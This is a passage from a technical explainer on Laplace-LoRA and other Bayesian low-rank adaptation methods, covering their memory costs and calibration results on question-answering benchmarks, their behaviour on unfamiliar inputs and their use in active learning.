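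The two measurements are compatible because they cover different stages and use different baselines. Fitting needs only layer inputs and gradients, which the algorithm immediately compresses into U and the small factors. This adds little memory compared with fine-tuning, which already stores every layer's intermediate results for its backward pass. Ordinary prediction has no backward pass and discards those results as it goes, but Laplace-LoRA has to keep them for every test input to compute the Jacobian.

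The stored intermediate results probably take up more memory than the finished Jacobian, especially if the software runs the backward passes for all inputs and options in parallel. For four questions with two options each and six million weights, the Jacobian has 48 million entries, or about 200 megabytes.

Several changes would reduce memory use. Software can process one input at a time. Because S(x) is a sum over layers, it can also add each layer's contribution during the backward pass and delete that layer's gradients immediately. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a question with two options needs only one backward pass, for the difference between the two logits.

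### Few answer options or a whole vocabulary

The number of backward passes grows with the number of outputs. Yang and colleagues kept the number of outputs small by using only the logits of the answer tokens, such as A, B, C and D or True and False. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and six million weights, the Jacobian for a single predicted token would have 192 billion entries and take up 768 gigabytes. A 100-token answer needs a new Jacobian for each token.

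Fitting also gets harder because the Fisher information averages over every label the model might predict. This takes up to four backward passes for a question with four options and up to 32,000 for a full vocabulary. The usual remedy is to sample one or a few labels from the predicted probabilities, which adds noise to the curvature estimate.

With 32,000 logits, drawing weights is more efficient than computing S(x). One Jacobian-vector product gives the change in all the logits at once, so k draws take k products per token, and Antorán, Padhy and colleagues found that k could be much smaller than the number of outputs. With only a few answer options, computing S(x) is more efficient. A two-option question needs one backward pass for the exact variance under the chosen Gaussian, whereas 50 draws would estimate it with a typical error of 20 percent.

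### Software

| Software | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Laplace library of Daxberger and colleagues | Full, KFAC and diagonal curvature, for all weights or the last layer (the default), with tuning of λ |
| *laplax*, by Weber and colleagues | Sampled and linearised predictions in JAX |
| Code from Yang and colleagues | Laplace-LoRA with low-rank KFAC |
| Code from Deng and colleagues | Nyström version |
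| BayesiPy, from Ortega and colleagues | Surrogate kernel experiments |
| Bayesian Adaptation Gym, from Samplawski and colleagues | Laplace-LoRA alongside temperature scaling, ensembles and newer Bayesian LoRA methods |

Bayesian Adaptation Gym is the most convenient starting point for comparing Laplace-LoRA with simpler methods on a current model. It loads language and vision-language models from Hugging Face and measures memory use and running time as well as calibration. Samplawski and colleagues ran most of their experiments on single 48 GB GPUs, but needed an 80 GB GPU for some of the most demanding ones.

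## How well calibrated are fine-tuned language models with it?

Laplace-LoRA removes most of the overconfidence of a language model that has overfitted a small dataset. Temperature scaling removes almost as much if the user can hold back some labelled examples. On several newer models, Laplace-LoRA has made calibration worse. Nearly all of the evidence comes from questions that a model answers with a single token.

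### The original experiment

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on six question-answering tasks: BoolQ, the small and medium versions of Winogrande, and three sets of four-option school science questions (ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA). They applied rank-8 LoRA adapters to the output layer and to the query and value matrices of the attention layers. They used only the logits of the answer tokens in training and testing.

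The first set of runs had no held-out data. Yang and colleagues stopped training after 5,000 steps, chose λ by maximising the marginal likelihood on the training set, and tested on each dataset's public validation questions. In this table and the rest of the section, ECE is in percent:

| Task | Training questions | ECE, fine-tuned model | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, fine-tuned model | NLL, last layer only | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
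|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande small | 640 | 31.2 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 31.0 | 7.4 | 3.28 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Winogrande medium | 2,558 | 23.0 | 7.4 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 16.1 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the fine-tuned model's on every task. Calibration improved most where training had repeated the same questions most often. Training ran for 5,000 steps of four questions each, or 20,000 questions in total. That is 31 passes through the small Winogrande set but only two through BoolQ, where the fine-tuned model was already fairly well calibrated.

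Three other methods that need no held-out data did much worse on the small datasets. On small Winogrande, Monte Carlo dropout, which averages ten runs with some connections randomly switched off at test time, had an NLL of 2.81. Averaging the last three saved checkpoints gave 2.58, and averaging three separately fine-tuned models gave 2.46. All three are far worse than the 0.69 from giving both answers equal probability. On BoolQ, however, the checkpoint average was slightly better than Laplace-LoRA, with an ECE of 1.2 and an NLL of 0.33.

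Differences of a few points in ECE mean little on test sets of this size. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero, because the accuracy in each bin is estimated from a limited number of questions. ARC-Challenge has 295 test questions. With 15 bins and confidences spread evenly from about 0.27 to 1, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 6 percent. Its expected ECE would be about 2 percent on the 1,267 Winogrande questions, so this test can't distinguish Laplace-LoRA's 2.1 percent from perfect calibration.

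NLL is a stricter test. A useful baseline is a forecast that gives every preferred answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. On small Winogrande, where accuracy was 67 percent, this baseline would have an NLL of 0.63, and Laplace-LoRA's 0.60 is only slightly better. On medium Winogrande the baseline would score 0.58, which is better than Laplace-LoRA's 0.63. Most of the improvement on these two tasks therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and relatively little from telling easy questions from hard ones.

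### Which weights and which curvature

Last-layer Laplace, which here covers only the adapter on the output layer, did poorly on most tasks when Yang and colleagues chose λ using the marginal likelihood. To find out why, they measured how much of the logits' standard deviation came from each part of the network. When Laplace covered all the adapters, almost all of the standard deviation came from the layers before the output layer. Last-layer Laplace treats those layers as fixed, so its logits hardly varied.

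Tuning λ on held-out data made the last-layer version's logit variances much larger and gave reasonable results. Yang and colleagues point out that this makes the output layer far more uncertain than a Bayesian analysis of all the adapters would. In effect, the extra variance in the output layer replaces the variance left out of the other layers.

The Gaussian did not need to cover all 32 of the model's layers either. Extending it from 8 to 16 layers lowered NLL on all six tasks, for example from 0.67 to 0.59 on medium Winogrande. On that task, NLL was 0.58 with 24 layers and 0.63 with all 32. Differences on the other tasks were smaller, and using all layers was never better than using 24.

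Diagonal curvature gave mixed results when λ was chosen by marginal likelihood. On BoolQ it raised ECE from 4.0 to 17.0 and NLL from 0.35 to 0.44, and on ARC-Challenge it lowered accuracy by three percentage points. When λ was tuned on held-out data, the diagonal version's NLL was within 0.01 of KFAC's on all six tasks.

KFAC's advantage in these experiments therefore came mainly from a better choice of λ. This fits the earlier point that λ sets most of the variance when a model is almost certain about its training examples.

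### Comparison with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs held-out data, so Yang and colleagues ran a second set of experiments that held back 20 percent of the training questions. They chose the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy, then fitted either a temperature or λ on the same held-out questions. The last column of this table repeats the earlier NLLs, for which Laplace-LoRA used no held-out data:

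| Task | ECE, temperature | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, temperature | NLL, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, Laplace-LoRA without held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande small | 12.8 | 7.8 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.6 | 7.5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Winogrande medium | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
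| BoolQ | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With the same held-out data, Laplace-LoRA had lower NLL than temperature scaling on every task, by 0.03 on average, and lower ECE on every task except ARC-Challenge. The difference between the two methods was small compared with the improvement from either. On small Winogrande, where the fine-tuned model's NLL was 2.75, temperature scaling achieved all but 0.02 of Laplace-LoRA's improvement. Still, Laplace-LoRA's consistently lower NLL suggests that the variance S(x) carries some information about individual questions that a single temperature cannot use.

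A user with few labels has to choose between Laplace-LoRA without held-out data and temperature scaling on held-out data. Laplace-LoRA had lower NLL on four tasks, by 0.01 to 0.08, but higher NLL on ARC-Easy (by 0.06) and medium Winogrande (by 0.05). The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs stopped at different points. Holding back a fifth of the data lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

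### RoBERTa and Mistral

Yang and colleagues repeated both sets of experiments with two sizes of RoBERTa on six text-classification tasks. Without held-out data, Laplace-LoRA with RoBERTa-large had the lowest NLL on four tasks and tied with Monte Carlo dropout on a fifth. For these results, Yang and colleagues chose λ by marginal likelihood. In experiments by Kuśmierczyk and colleagues, choosing λ this way made the same model badly underconfident on other tasks.

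With RoBERTa-base, Monte Carlo dropout or the checkpoint average matched or beat Laplace-LoRA on every task. Yang and colleagues suspect that dropout did better on RoBERTa because the standard set-up adds a hidden layer with its own dropout before the output. With held-out data, the NLLs of Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling differed by at most 0.02 on every task for both model sizes.

One RoBERTa-base result shows a limit of both methods. On WNLI, a small test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, the fine-tuned model was right only 22.5 percent of the time, much worse than guessing. Laplace-LoRA lowered its NLL from 3.10 to 1.38 but left its ECE at 51 percent. With two classes, averaging cannot change the preferred answer or lower the confidence in it below one half, so no choice of λ could have brought the ECE below 27.5 percent.

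On Mistral-7B, a newer model than Llama2-7B, Laplace-LoRA again had lower NLL than the fine-tuned model on all six question-answering tasks. But it raised ECE on the two ARC tasks, from 16.1 to 21.8 on ARC-Challenge and from 8.5 to 21.6 on ARC-Easy. These results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 6.7 and 8.1 points.

At least 11 points of the ARC-Easy ECE must come from underconfidence. The model was right 89.4 percent of the time and confidence cannot exceed 100 percent, so overconfidence can contribute at most 10.6 points. NLL still fell from 0.75 to 0.48, because it penalises a few confident errors more heavily than a moderate loss of confidence on many correct answers.

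### Methods that learn or search for the noise

Unlike Laplace-LoRA, later Bayesian LoRA methods sample weights and run the full network, usually ten times per question, so they need no Jacobian at prediction time. Most also change how training works.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, criticise Laplace-LoRA for estimating the posterior in two stages. The fine-tuned weights limit what any later step can achieve, because the second stage only adds a covariance around them. BLoB instead learns a mean M and a standard deviation Ω for every entry of A during fine-tuning. Each training step draws A at random, computes the usual loss, and adds the penalty

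(‖M‖² + ‖Ω‖²) / (2σ_p²) − Σ log Ω_ij

where σ_p is the prior standard deviation. The first part pulls the means towards zero and limits the noise, and the second pushes the noise up. If an entry has no effect on the loss, the penalty is smallest at Ω_ij = σ_p, so the entry keeps its prior width, as an unconstrained weight does under Laplace. Entries that matter for the training data end up with less noise.

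BLoB samples A and keeps B fixed during sampling. LoRA starts with B at zero so that the adapted model initially matches the pretrained one, and Wang and colleagues explain that noise in both matrices would make early training unstable. Because only A is random, the update BA is linear in the random weights. It therefore contains no product of two random changes, which is the term that the linear expansion drops in Laplace-LoRA. The rest of the network is still nonlinear.

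ScalaBL (2025), which shares several authors with Bayesian Adaptation Gym, learns fewer variances than BLoB. It inserts a random vector s, with one entry per unit of rank, between the two matrices, so the update becomes B diag(s) A. For a rank-8 adapter with 4,096 inputs, ScalaBL learns 8 variances, compared with 32,768 for BLoB.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone, as Laplace-LoRA does, but replace the curvature with a search for a single noise level:

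1. Decompose B into U diag(d) Vᵀ, its singular value decomposition. Use U diag(d) as the new B and VᵀA as the new A, which leaves their product unchanged.

2. Add Gaussian noise to the new A, with standard deviation σ_q/d_i in row i. Multiplying by the new B cancels the d_i, so the noise in the weight update has the same size in all r directions that the adapter can change.

3. Find the largest σ_q that keeps the loss on a reference dataset, usually the training set, within 0.3 percent of its original value.

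Rescaling the noise by d_i stops the uncertainty from changing when B is doubled and A is halved, which leaves the function unchanged. The third step has a weakness. If a model has overfitted until its training loss is 0.01, a tolerance of 0.3 percent lets the loss rise by only 0.00003, which may leave room for very little noise in the models that need it most. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that overfitted adapters can take a larger tolerance.

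Bayesian-LoRA, by Lin and colleagues, builds on sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise a dataset with a few representative points. Ordinary LoRA is the special case in which the uncertainty shrinks to zero. The method adds about 420,000 parameters, and Lin and colleagues report reductions of up to 84 percent in ECE and 76 percent in NLL on models with 7 to 30 billion weights. Laplace-LoRA's best case, on small Winogrande, was a reduction of 93 percent in ECE and 81 percent in NLL. These best-case percentages are a poor guide to which method is better because they depend on how overconfident the starting model was.

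### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Bayesian Adaptation Gym gives the fairest comparison because it tests the methods on the same models, tasks and training schedule. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and, for questions about images, Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 8 billion. By default, they used rank 8 and trained for 5,000 steps of four questions each, and they averaged the results over four random seeds. Other ranks gave similar results. Each method used the settings from its original code.

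Samplawski and colleagues criticise the tasks that most earlier papers used. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 percent, so the model had already learned nearly everything it needed from pretraining. On such a task, a Bayesian method is just a compute-intensive way to recalibrate the model. They added tasks with more to learn, such as matching a plot to its formula, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67 to 97 percent.

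Fine-tuning can worsen calibration even when it barely improves accuracy. On MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, it raised accuracy only from 50.2 to 51.3 percent but raised NLL from 1.75 to 4.76. In such a case, it would be better to keep the pretrained model than to fine-tune it and then correct its calibration.

On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with the more complex methods. For Qwen3-8B, it lowered the fine-tuned model's NLL from 0.350 to 0.221, compared with 0.210 for ScalaBL, 0.217 for BLoB, 0.245 for Laplace-LoRA and 0.268 for the search of Shi and colleagues. All had accuracies between 91.9 and 92.5 percent.

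Laplace-LoRA's results depended heavily on the model. On ARC-Challenge they got worse as the models got larger:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, Laplace-LoRA | ECE, fine-tuned | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, fine-tuned | NLL, temperature | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 60.1% | 58.3% | 36.3 | 5.7 | 3.96 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 1.7B | 78.0% | 77.1% | 20.0 | 18.3 | 1.97 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
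| 4B | 88.7% | 85.5% | 10.0 | 31.9 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 8B | 91.2% | 87.9% | 7.9 | 42.9 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 14B | 93.5% | 90.1% | 5.7 | 45.7 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.85 |

With 8 billion weights, Laplace-LoRA was right 87.9 percent of the time, but its average confidence was probably around 45 percent. The Gaussian was far too wide, which suggests that λ was too small. Tuning λ for NLL on held-out data would have avoided this, because a very large λ returns the fine-tuned model's own predictions, which had lower NLL than Laplace-LoRA's at 8 and 14 billion weights.

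If the benchmark set λ by maximising the marginal likelihood, that would explain the pattern. Larger models fit the training questions with more certainty, which lowers the λ this method selects. The rise in ECE on Mistral-7B's two ARC tasks looks like a milder case of the same failure. In both cases the fine-tuned model was much more accurate than Llama2-7B, so it had less overconfidence to remove.

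Laplace-LoRA did better on some other tasks, but not consistently. With the 8-billion-weight vision model, it had the lowest ECE of the nine methods on MathVerse, at 6.9 percent. On SLAKE, which asks yes-or-no questions about medical scans, it had the highest, at 10.9 percent, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 10.0 percent. On the plot-matching task, with 10,000 training questions, the fine-tuned model had an ECE of 1.6 percent, and Laplace-LoRA barely changed it.

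The benchmark also shows that a useless model can have a low ECE. On the small version of Winogrande with Qwen3-0.6B, BLoB had an ECE of 1.6 percent, compared with 40.1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. But BLoB's accuracy on this two-option test was 50.1 percent and its NLL was 0.694, about what guessing gives. BLoB's training penalty had apparently kept this small model from learning the task at all.

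### The effect of more training data

Winogrande's training sets are nested, which allowed Samplawski and colleagues to vary the amount of data and keep the test questions the same. The table gives test NLL for Qwen3-8B. Its last row is a calculation from the fine-tuned model's accuracy and gives the NLL of the constant forecast described earlier:

| Method | 160 questions | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
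|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten models | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Same confidence for every question | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

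Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods help most when training data are scarce, and that all methods converge as the data grow. The comparison with the fine-tuned model supports this. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest NLL of the Bayesian methods at 160 questions and the lowest of all methods at 10,234. Its ECE was less good with little data, at 18.9 percent with 640 questions compared with 10.8 percent for BLoB.

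Every run in the table presumably had the same 5,000 steps, so the number of passes through the training set fell as its size grew, from 125 for 160 questions to two for 10,234. Part of the convergence may therefore reflect less repetition, and a user who stopped earlier on a small dataset would have less miscalibration to correct.

With 160 or 640 questions, no method beat the constant forecast, which uses the model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Temperature scaling cannot produce this forecast because it shrinks all logit gaps by the same factor, which never makes them equal. With 2,558 questions, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and ScalaBL all beat both the constant forecast and temperature scaling. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that treating questions differently can help on familiar data, but it appears only in the middle of the range of question counts.

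### The value of working without held-out data

The benchmark gave temperature scaling an unrealistic advantage on Winogrande, because Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 held-out questions from the largest training set. A user with only 160 labelled training questions would not have 30,000 more for fitting the temperature, so the method's narrow lead at 160 and 640 questions is an upper limit on what it could do for such a user. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had a more realistic 299 held-out questions and still beat Laplace-LoRA on every model except the smallest.

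In principle, Laplace-LoRA is most valuable when labels are too scarce to hold any back, but its results in that setting are mixed. It worked well on Llama2-7B and RoBERTa-large when λ was chosen using only the training set, but the Mistral and Qwen3 results show that the same method can make a slightly overconfident model very underconfident. A user without held-out data would not notice, because the problem barely shows up in training accuracy or loss.

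Held-out predictions are also practical to collect when models are small and runs are short. Samplawski and colleagues report that a typical fine-tuning run took 5 to 20 minutes. A user could split the data into five parts, fine-tune five times with a different part left out each time, and collect a held-out prediction for every question. The user could then fit a temperature, or λ, to these predictions before a final run on all the data. A temperature fitted to models trained on 80 percent of the data may not exactly suit one trained on all of it, so the procedure would need its own test. It would at least reveal a gap as large as 45 percent average confidence at 88 percent accuracy.

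A user who already has held-out data can fit either a temperature or λ. On Llama2-7B, Laplace-LoRA's NLL is about 0.03 lower than that of temperature scaling, but it requires computing Jacobians and using the extra memory described in the previous section. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling as the simpler option for users who mainly want a calibrated classifier.

### Longer answers

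Yang and colleagues and Samplawski and colleagues test only answers that can be reduced to one token among a few options. Some prompts in the benchmark tell the model to output only the letter of its choice. People mostly use language models to write sentences, code or long chains of reasoning, and good calibration on multiple-choice answers does not show that the probabilities of a longer answer are useful. Lin and colleagues go somewhat further by also testing language modelling and mathematical reasoning.

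One difficulty is that the same uncertain weights produce every token of an answer, so the errors of different tokens are related. Suppose two settings of the weights are equally plausible, and one gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.99 while the other gives each 0.5. Averaging separately at each token gives 0.745 per token, and the product over 100 tokens is about 10⁻¹³. Averaging the probabilities of the whole answer gives 0.18, because the first setting gives the answer a probability of 0.37 and the second almost zero.

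The second calculation is the correct Bayesian one. For a linearised network, this means drawing a weight change, using it for every token in the answer, and averaging the answer's probability over many such draws. A direct extension of Laplace-LoRA would instead compute S(x) separately for each token and average the softmax there. This is the first calculation, and it can make long answers look far less probable than they are.

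The probability of a sequence of tokens, even if correct, is not the probability that the answer is right, because answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", split the probability between them. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings, but Shi and colleagues object that it does not model a distribution over the weights. Other common methods ask the model to state its confidence, or sample several answers and check how often they agree. These methods don't need a Jacobian to handle long answers, so they are the baselines that Laplace-LoRA would have to beat on long answers.

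## Does the uncertainty rise on unfamiliar inputs, and does that help decisions?

A single temperature can correct most of the overconfidence on familiar inputs, so S(x) must help elsewhere to justify computing it. The obvious test is on inputs unlike the training data, where a temperature fitted to familiar inputs may be wrong.

### The limit far from the data

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class networks built from linear layers and ReLU activations. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the logit is a linear function of the input. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number δ. Matthias Hein and others proved in 2019 that δx eventually stays in one region, where

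f(δx) = δ(u·x) + c

The vector u and the number c depend on the weights but not on δ. Unless u·x is zero, the logit's magnitude grows without limit as δ increases, and the trained network's confidence approaches 1, however little δx resembles the training data. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because the magnitude of δ(u·x)/T also grows without limit.

The logit's sensitivity to the weights grows at the same rate. If a is the gradient of u·x with respect to the weights and b is the gradient of c, the Jacobian at δx is δa + b, and the logit variance is

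v(δx) = δ² aΣaᵀ + 2δ aΣbᵀ + bΣbᵀ

For large δ the first term dominates, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to δ, as the logit does. The probit formula divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8). The two factors of δ cancel, and the averaged confidence approaches

σ(|u·x| / √(π aΣaᵀ/8))

This is below 1 whenever aΣaᵀ is above zero. Suppose the logit at δx is 2δ and its standard deviation is 1.5δ:

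| Scale δ | Logit | Standard deviation | Trained network's confidence | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.881 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.881 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 1.000 | 0.892 |
| limit | | | 1 | 0.894 |

The exact average has a similar limit of 0.909, the probability that a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 is positive.

### Why the limit does not guarantee caution

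In the table, averaged confidence rises with distance. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general for networks without bias weights, with confidence increasing towards its limit beyond some scale. The theorem therefore puts a ceiling on confidence but does not make it fall as inputs become less familiar.

The ceiling on confidence can also be very close to 1. For last-layer Laplace, let w* be the trained last-layer weights and e the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The logit is at most ‖w*‖ times the length of the layer's input, and its standard deviation is at least √e times that length. The confidence far away is therefore at most σ(‖w*‖ / √(πe/8)). If ‖w*‖ is 2 and e is 0.01, this bound differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁴. Plenty of training data can make e that small, because e = 1/(c + λ), where c is the largest curvature. The approximations that drop all variance outside a few weight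 directions have e = 0, so the bound gives no ceiling for them.

The theorem does not cover inputs closer to the data, and most unfamiliar inputs are not enormous. A photograph of a house number, for example, has the same range of pixel values as a photograph of a cat. Whether the house number gets a larger logit variance depends on whether the network's Jacobian at that input points in weight directions that the training data left unconstrained.

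The theorem doesn't cover current language models either. They contain normalisation layers and softmax attention, so their logits are not piecewise linear in the input, and text can't be scaled by a factor such as 2,000.

Lowering λ lowers confidence both near the training data and far from it. Kristiadi and colleagues consider the usual search on held-out data inadequate for choosing λ, since all of that data is close to the training data. They instead chose the prior variance that gave both a low loss on held-out images and a high entropy on images of random noise.

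### Tests on images

The first experiment trained classifiers on pairs of easily confused classes and tested them on noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 100. Average confidence on the noise was 99 to 100 percent for the trained networks and 51 to 68 percent with last-layer Laplace. Last-layer Laplace also lowered confidence on familiar images. For a pair of handwritten digits, it fell from 99.9 to 79.4 percent, which is probably far below the classifier's accuracy.

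With more than two classes, they also tested on ordinary images from other datasets. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5. Here the score was one minus the confidence:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Confidence on them, trained network | Confidence on them, last-layer Laplace | AUROC, trained network | AUROC, last-layer Laplace |
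|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 82.3% | 70.2% | 0.892 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 43.4% | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 53.5% | 42.7% | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| Handwritten digits | Noise × 2,000 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 0.109 | 1.000 |

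On realistic unfamiliar images, confidence fell a lot but AUROC rose by only 0.006 to 0.028. Confidence on familiar images also fell, so the two groups were only slightly easier to tell apart. Temperature scaling reached an AUROC of 0.961 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers, about halfway between the two methods.

The Gaussian approximation eliminated overconfidence on noise images for the CIFAR-10 network but barely reduced it for the digit network, where the upper limit on confidence was evidently close to 1. Noise images were also used in choosing the prior, which makes the CIFAR-10 result somewhat less impressive.

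### Questions on other subjects

For language models, Yang and colleagues took Llama2-7B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions and tested it on other multiple-choice questions. The two ARC sets are also school science. The other four subjects come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. λ came from the marginal likelihood on the OpenBookQA training set:

| Test questions | Accuracy, fine-tuned model | ECE, fine-tuned model | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, fine-tuned model | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
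|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.7% | 15.8 | 6.2 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9% | 22.2 | 8.8 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Health | 48.3% | 34.2 | 17.9 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Computer science | 42.0% | 34.2 | 15.8 | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| Engineering | 41.2% | 38.4 | 25.5 | 2.19 | 1.58 |
| Law | 37.4% | 35.2 | 24.7 | 2.12 | 1.74 |

Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE and NLL of the six methods on every set, but its errors were still large. Assigning equal probability to four options gives an NLL of 1.39. Laplace-LoRA did worse than that on health, engineering and law, and only slightly better on computer science.

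It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising unfamiliar questions, because Laplace-LoRA lowered confidence by similar amounts on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, as a general lowering of confidence would. If nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence, Laplace-LoRA lowered the fine-tuned model's average confidence from about 76 to 61 percent on computer science and from about 73 to 62 percent on law. On OpenBookQA itself, it lowered confidence from about 95 percent to 85 percent or less.

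Last-layer Laplace barely helped. Its ECE was 30.3 on computer science and 39.7 on engineering, where it did slightly worse than no correction. Yang and colleagues report that when they tuned λ on held-out data instead, both versions typically improved on the other methods under these shifts.

Samplawski and colleagues consider this a poor test of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because accuracy on the new subjects depends mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on elementary science does little to help or hurt accuracy on law.

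### Unfamiliar texts and noisy scans

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty can be used to detect texts from another task. For their RoBERTa-large models, the unfamiliar texts were news stories for the three sentiment tasks and film reviews for the news task. They scored each text by the mutual information between the label and the logits, which is meant to isolate model uncertainty.

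With their estimate of λ, AUROC was 0.79 to 0.81 on the sentiment tasks and 0.83 to 0.90 on the news task, depending on the number of training examples. On sentiment, the estimate beat a λ tuned on held-out data in 30 of 34 runs and the marginal likelihood in all 34. On news, the tuned λ beat the estimate by 0.01 to 0.02. The marginal likelihood was much worse there with few examples, but was the best of the three with 4,096.

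An AUROC of 0.8 means that one in five random pairs of a film review and a news story is ranked the wrong way round, which is modest for a distinction a person can make at a glance. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues left the fine-tuned model out of the comparison because it has no weight distribution and therefore no mutual information. The entropy of its predictions would still have been a useful baseline. Without it, the experiment compares ways of choosing λ but can't show whether adding the Gaussian improves on the fine-tuned model alone.

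In Bayesian Adaptation Gym, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to answer yes-or-no questions about medical scans. They then added random noise to the test scans, with a standard deviation of 1 to 128 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and left the questions unchanged. Accuracy and NLL got worse for every method as the noise increased.

At the highest noise level, the average predictive entropy of wrong answers stayed low for the fine-tuned model and was much higher for Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and Training-Free Bayesianization. Temperature scaling was again competitive. A method that lowers confidence in every answer, right or wrong, will do well on this measure, so this result doesn't show that any method is less confident in its errors than in its correct answers.

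Another test in the benchmark changed the format of logic problems. Models trained on circuit drawings did well on the same problems written as formulas, but models trained on formulas did poorly on drawings. A change of format can therefore be unfamiliar to a model in only one direction, even if a person would consider the two versions equivalent.

### Active learning

Uncertainty can be useful even if it is badly scaled, provided it ranks inputs well. Active learning depends on such a ranking: the model picks the examples whose labels would teach it the most. Samplawski and colleagues tested this on their task of matching a plot to its formula, with Qwen3-VL-8B and a pool of 10,000 questions:

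1. Label ten random questions.

2. Fine-tune a new adapter from scratch on all the labelled questions, for 1,000 steps.

3. Draw 1,000 random questions from the pool and score each one. The Bayesian methods used mutual information, and the others used predictive entropy.

4. Label the ten questions with the highest scores, add them to the training set and return to step 2.

All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower NLL than the non-Bayesian ones. ScalaBL did especially well, and deep ensembles and Training-Free Bayesianization were also strong.

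Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA did worse because its curvature estimate is poor when the training set is so small. The choice of λ could also explain the result. With so few training questions, the Gaussian is almost entirely determined by the prior. If the benchmark chose λ by maximising the marginal likelihood, that prior was probably far too wide, as it was for RoBERTa-large. Repeating the experiment with a fixed, larger λ would help separate the two explanations.

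Each method in this test chose the questions to label and also made the predictions, so its NLL depends on both how useful its choices were and how good its probabilities were. Also training every method on randomly chosen questions would separate the two effects. The benchmark scored each question separately, which can waste labels on near-copies of the same question. Linearised Laplace could avoid this by using the covariances between the logits of different questions.

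### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best value of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, such as the yield of a chemical process. A surrogate model predicts the function's value at untried inputs, with an error bar, and a rule called an acquisition function uses both to pick the next input. The standard surrogate is a Gaussian process with a simple kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs.

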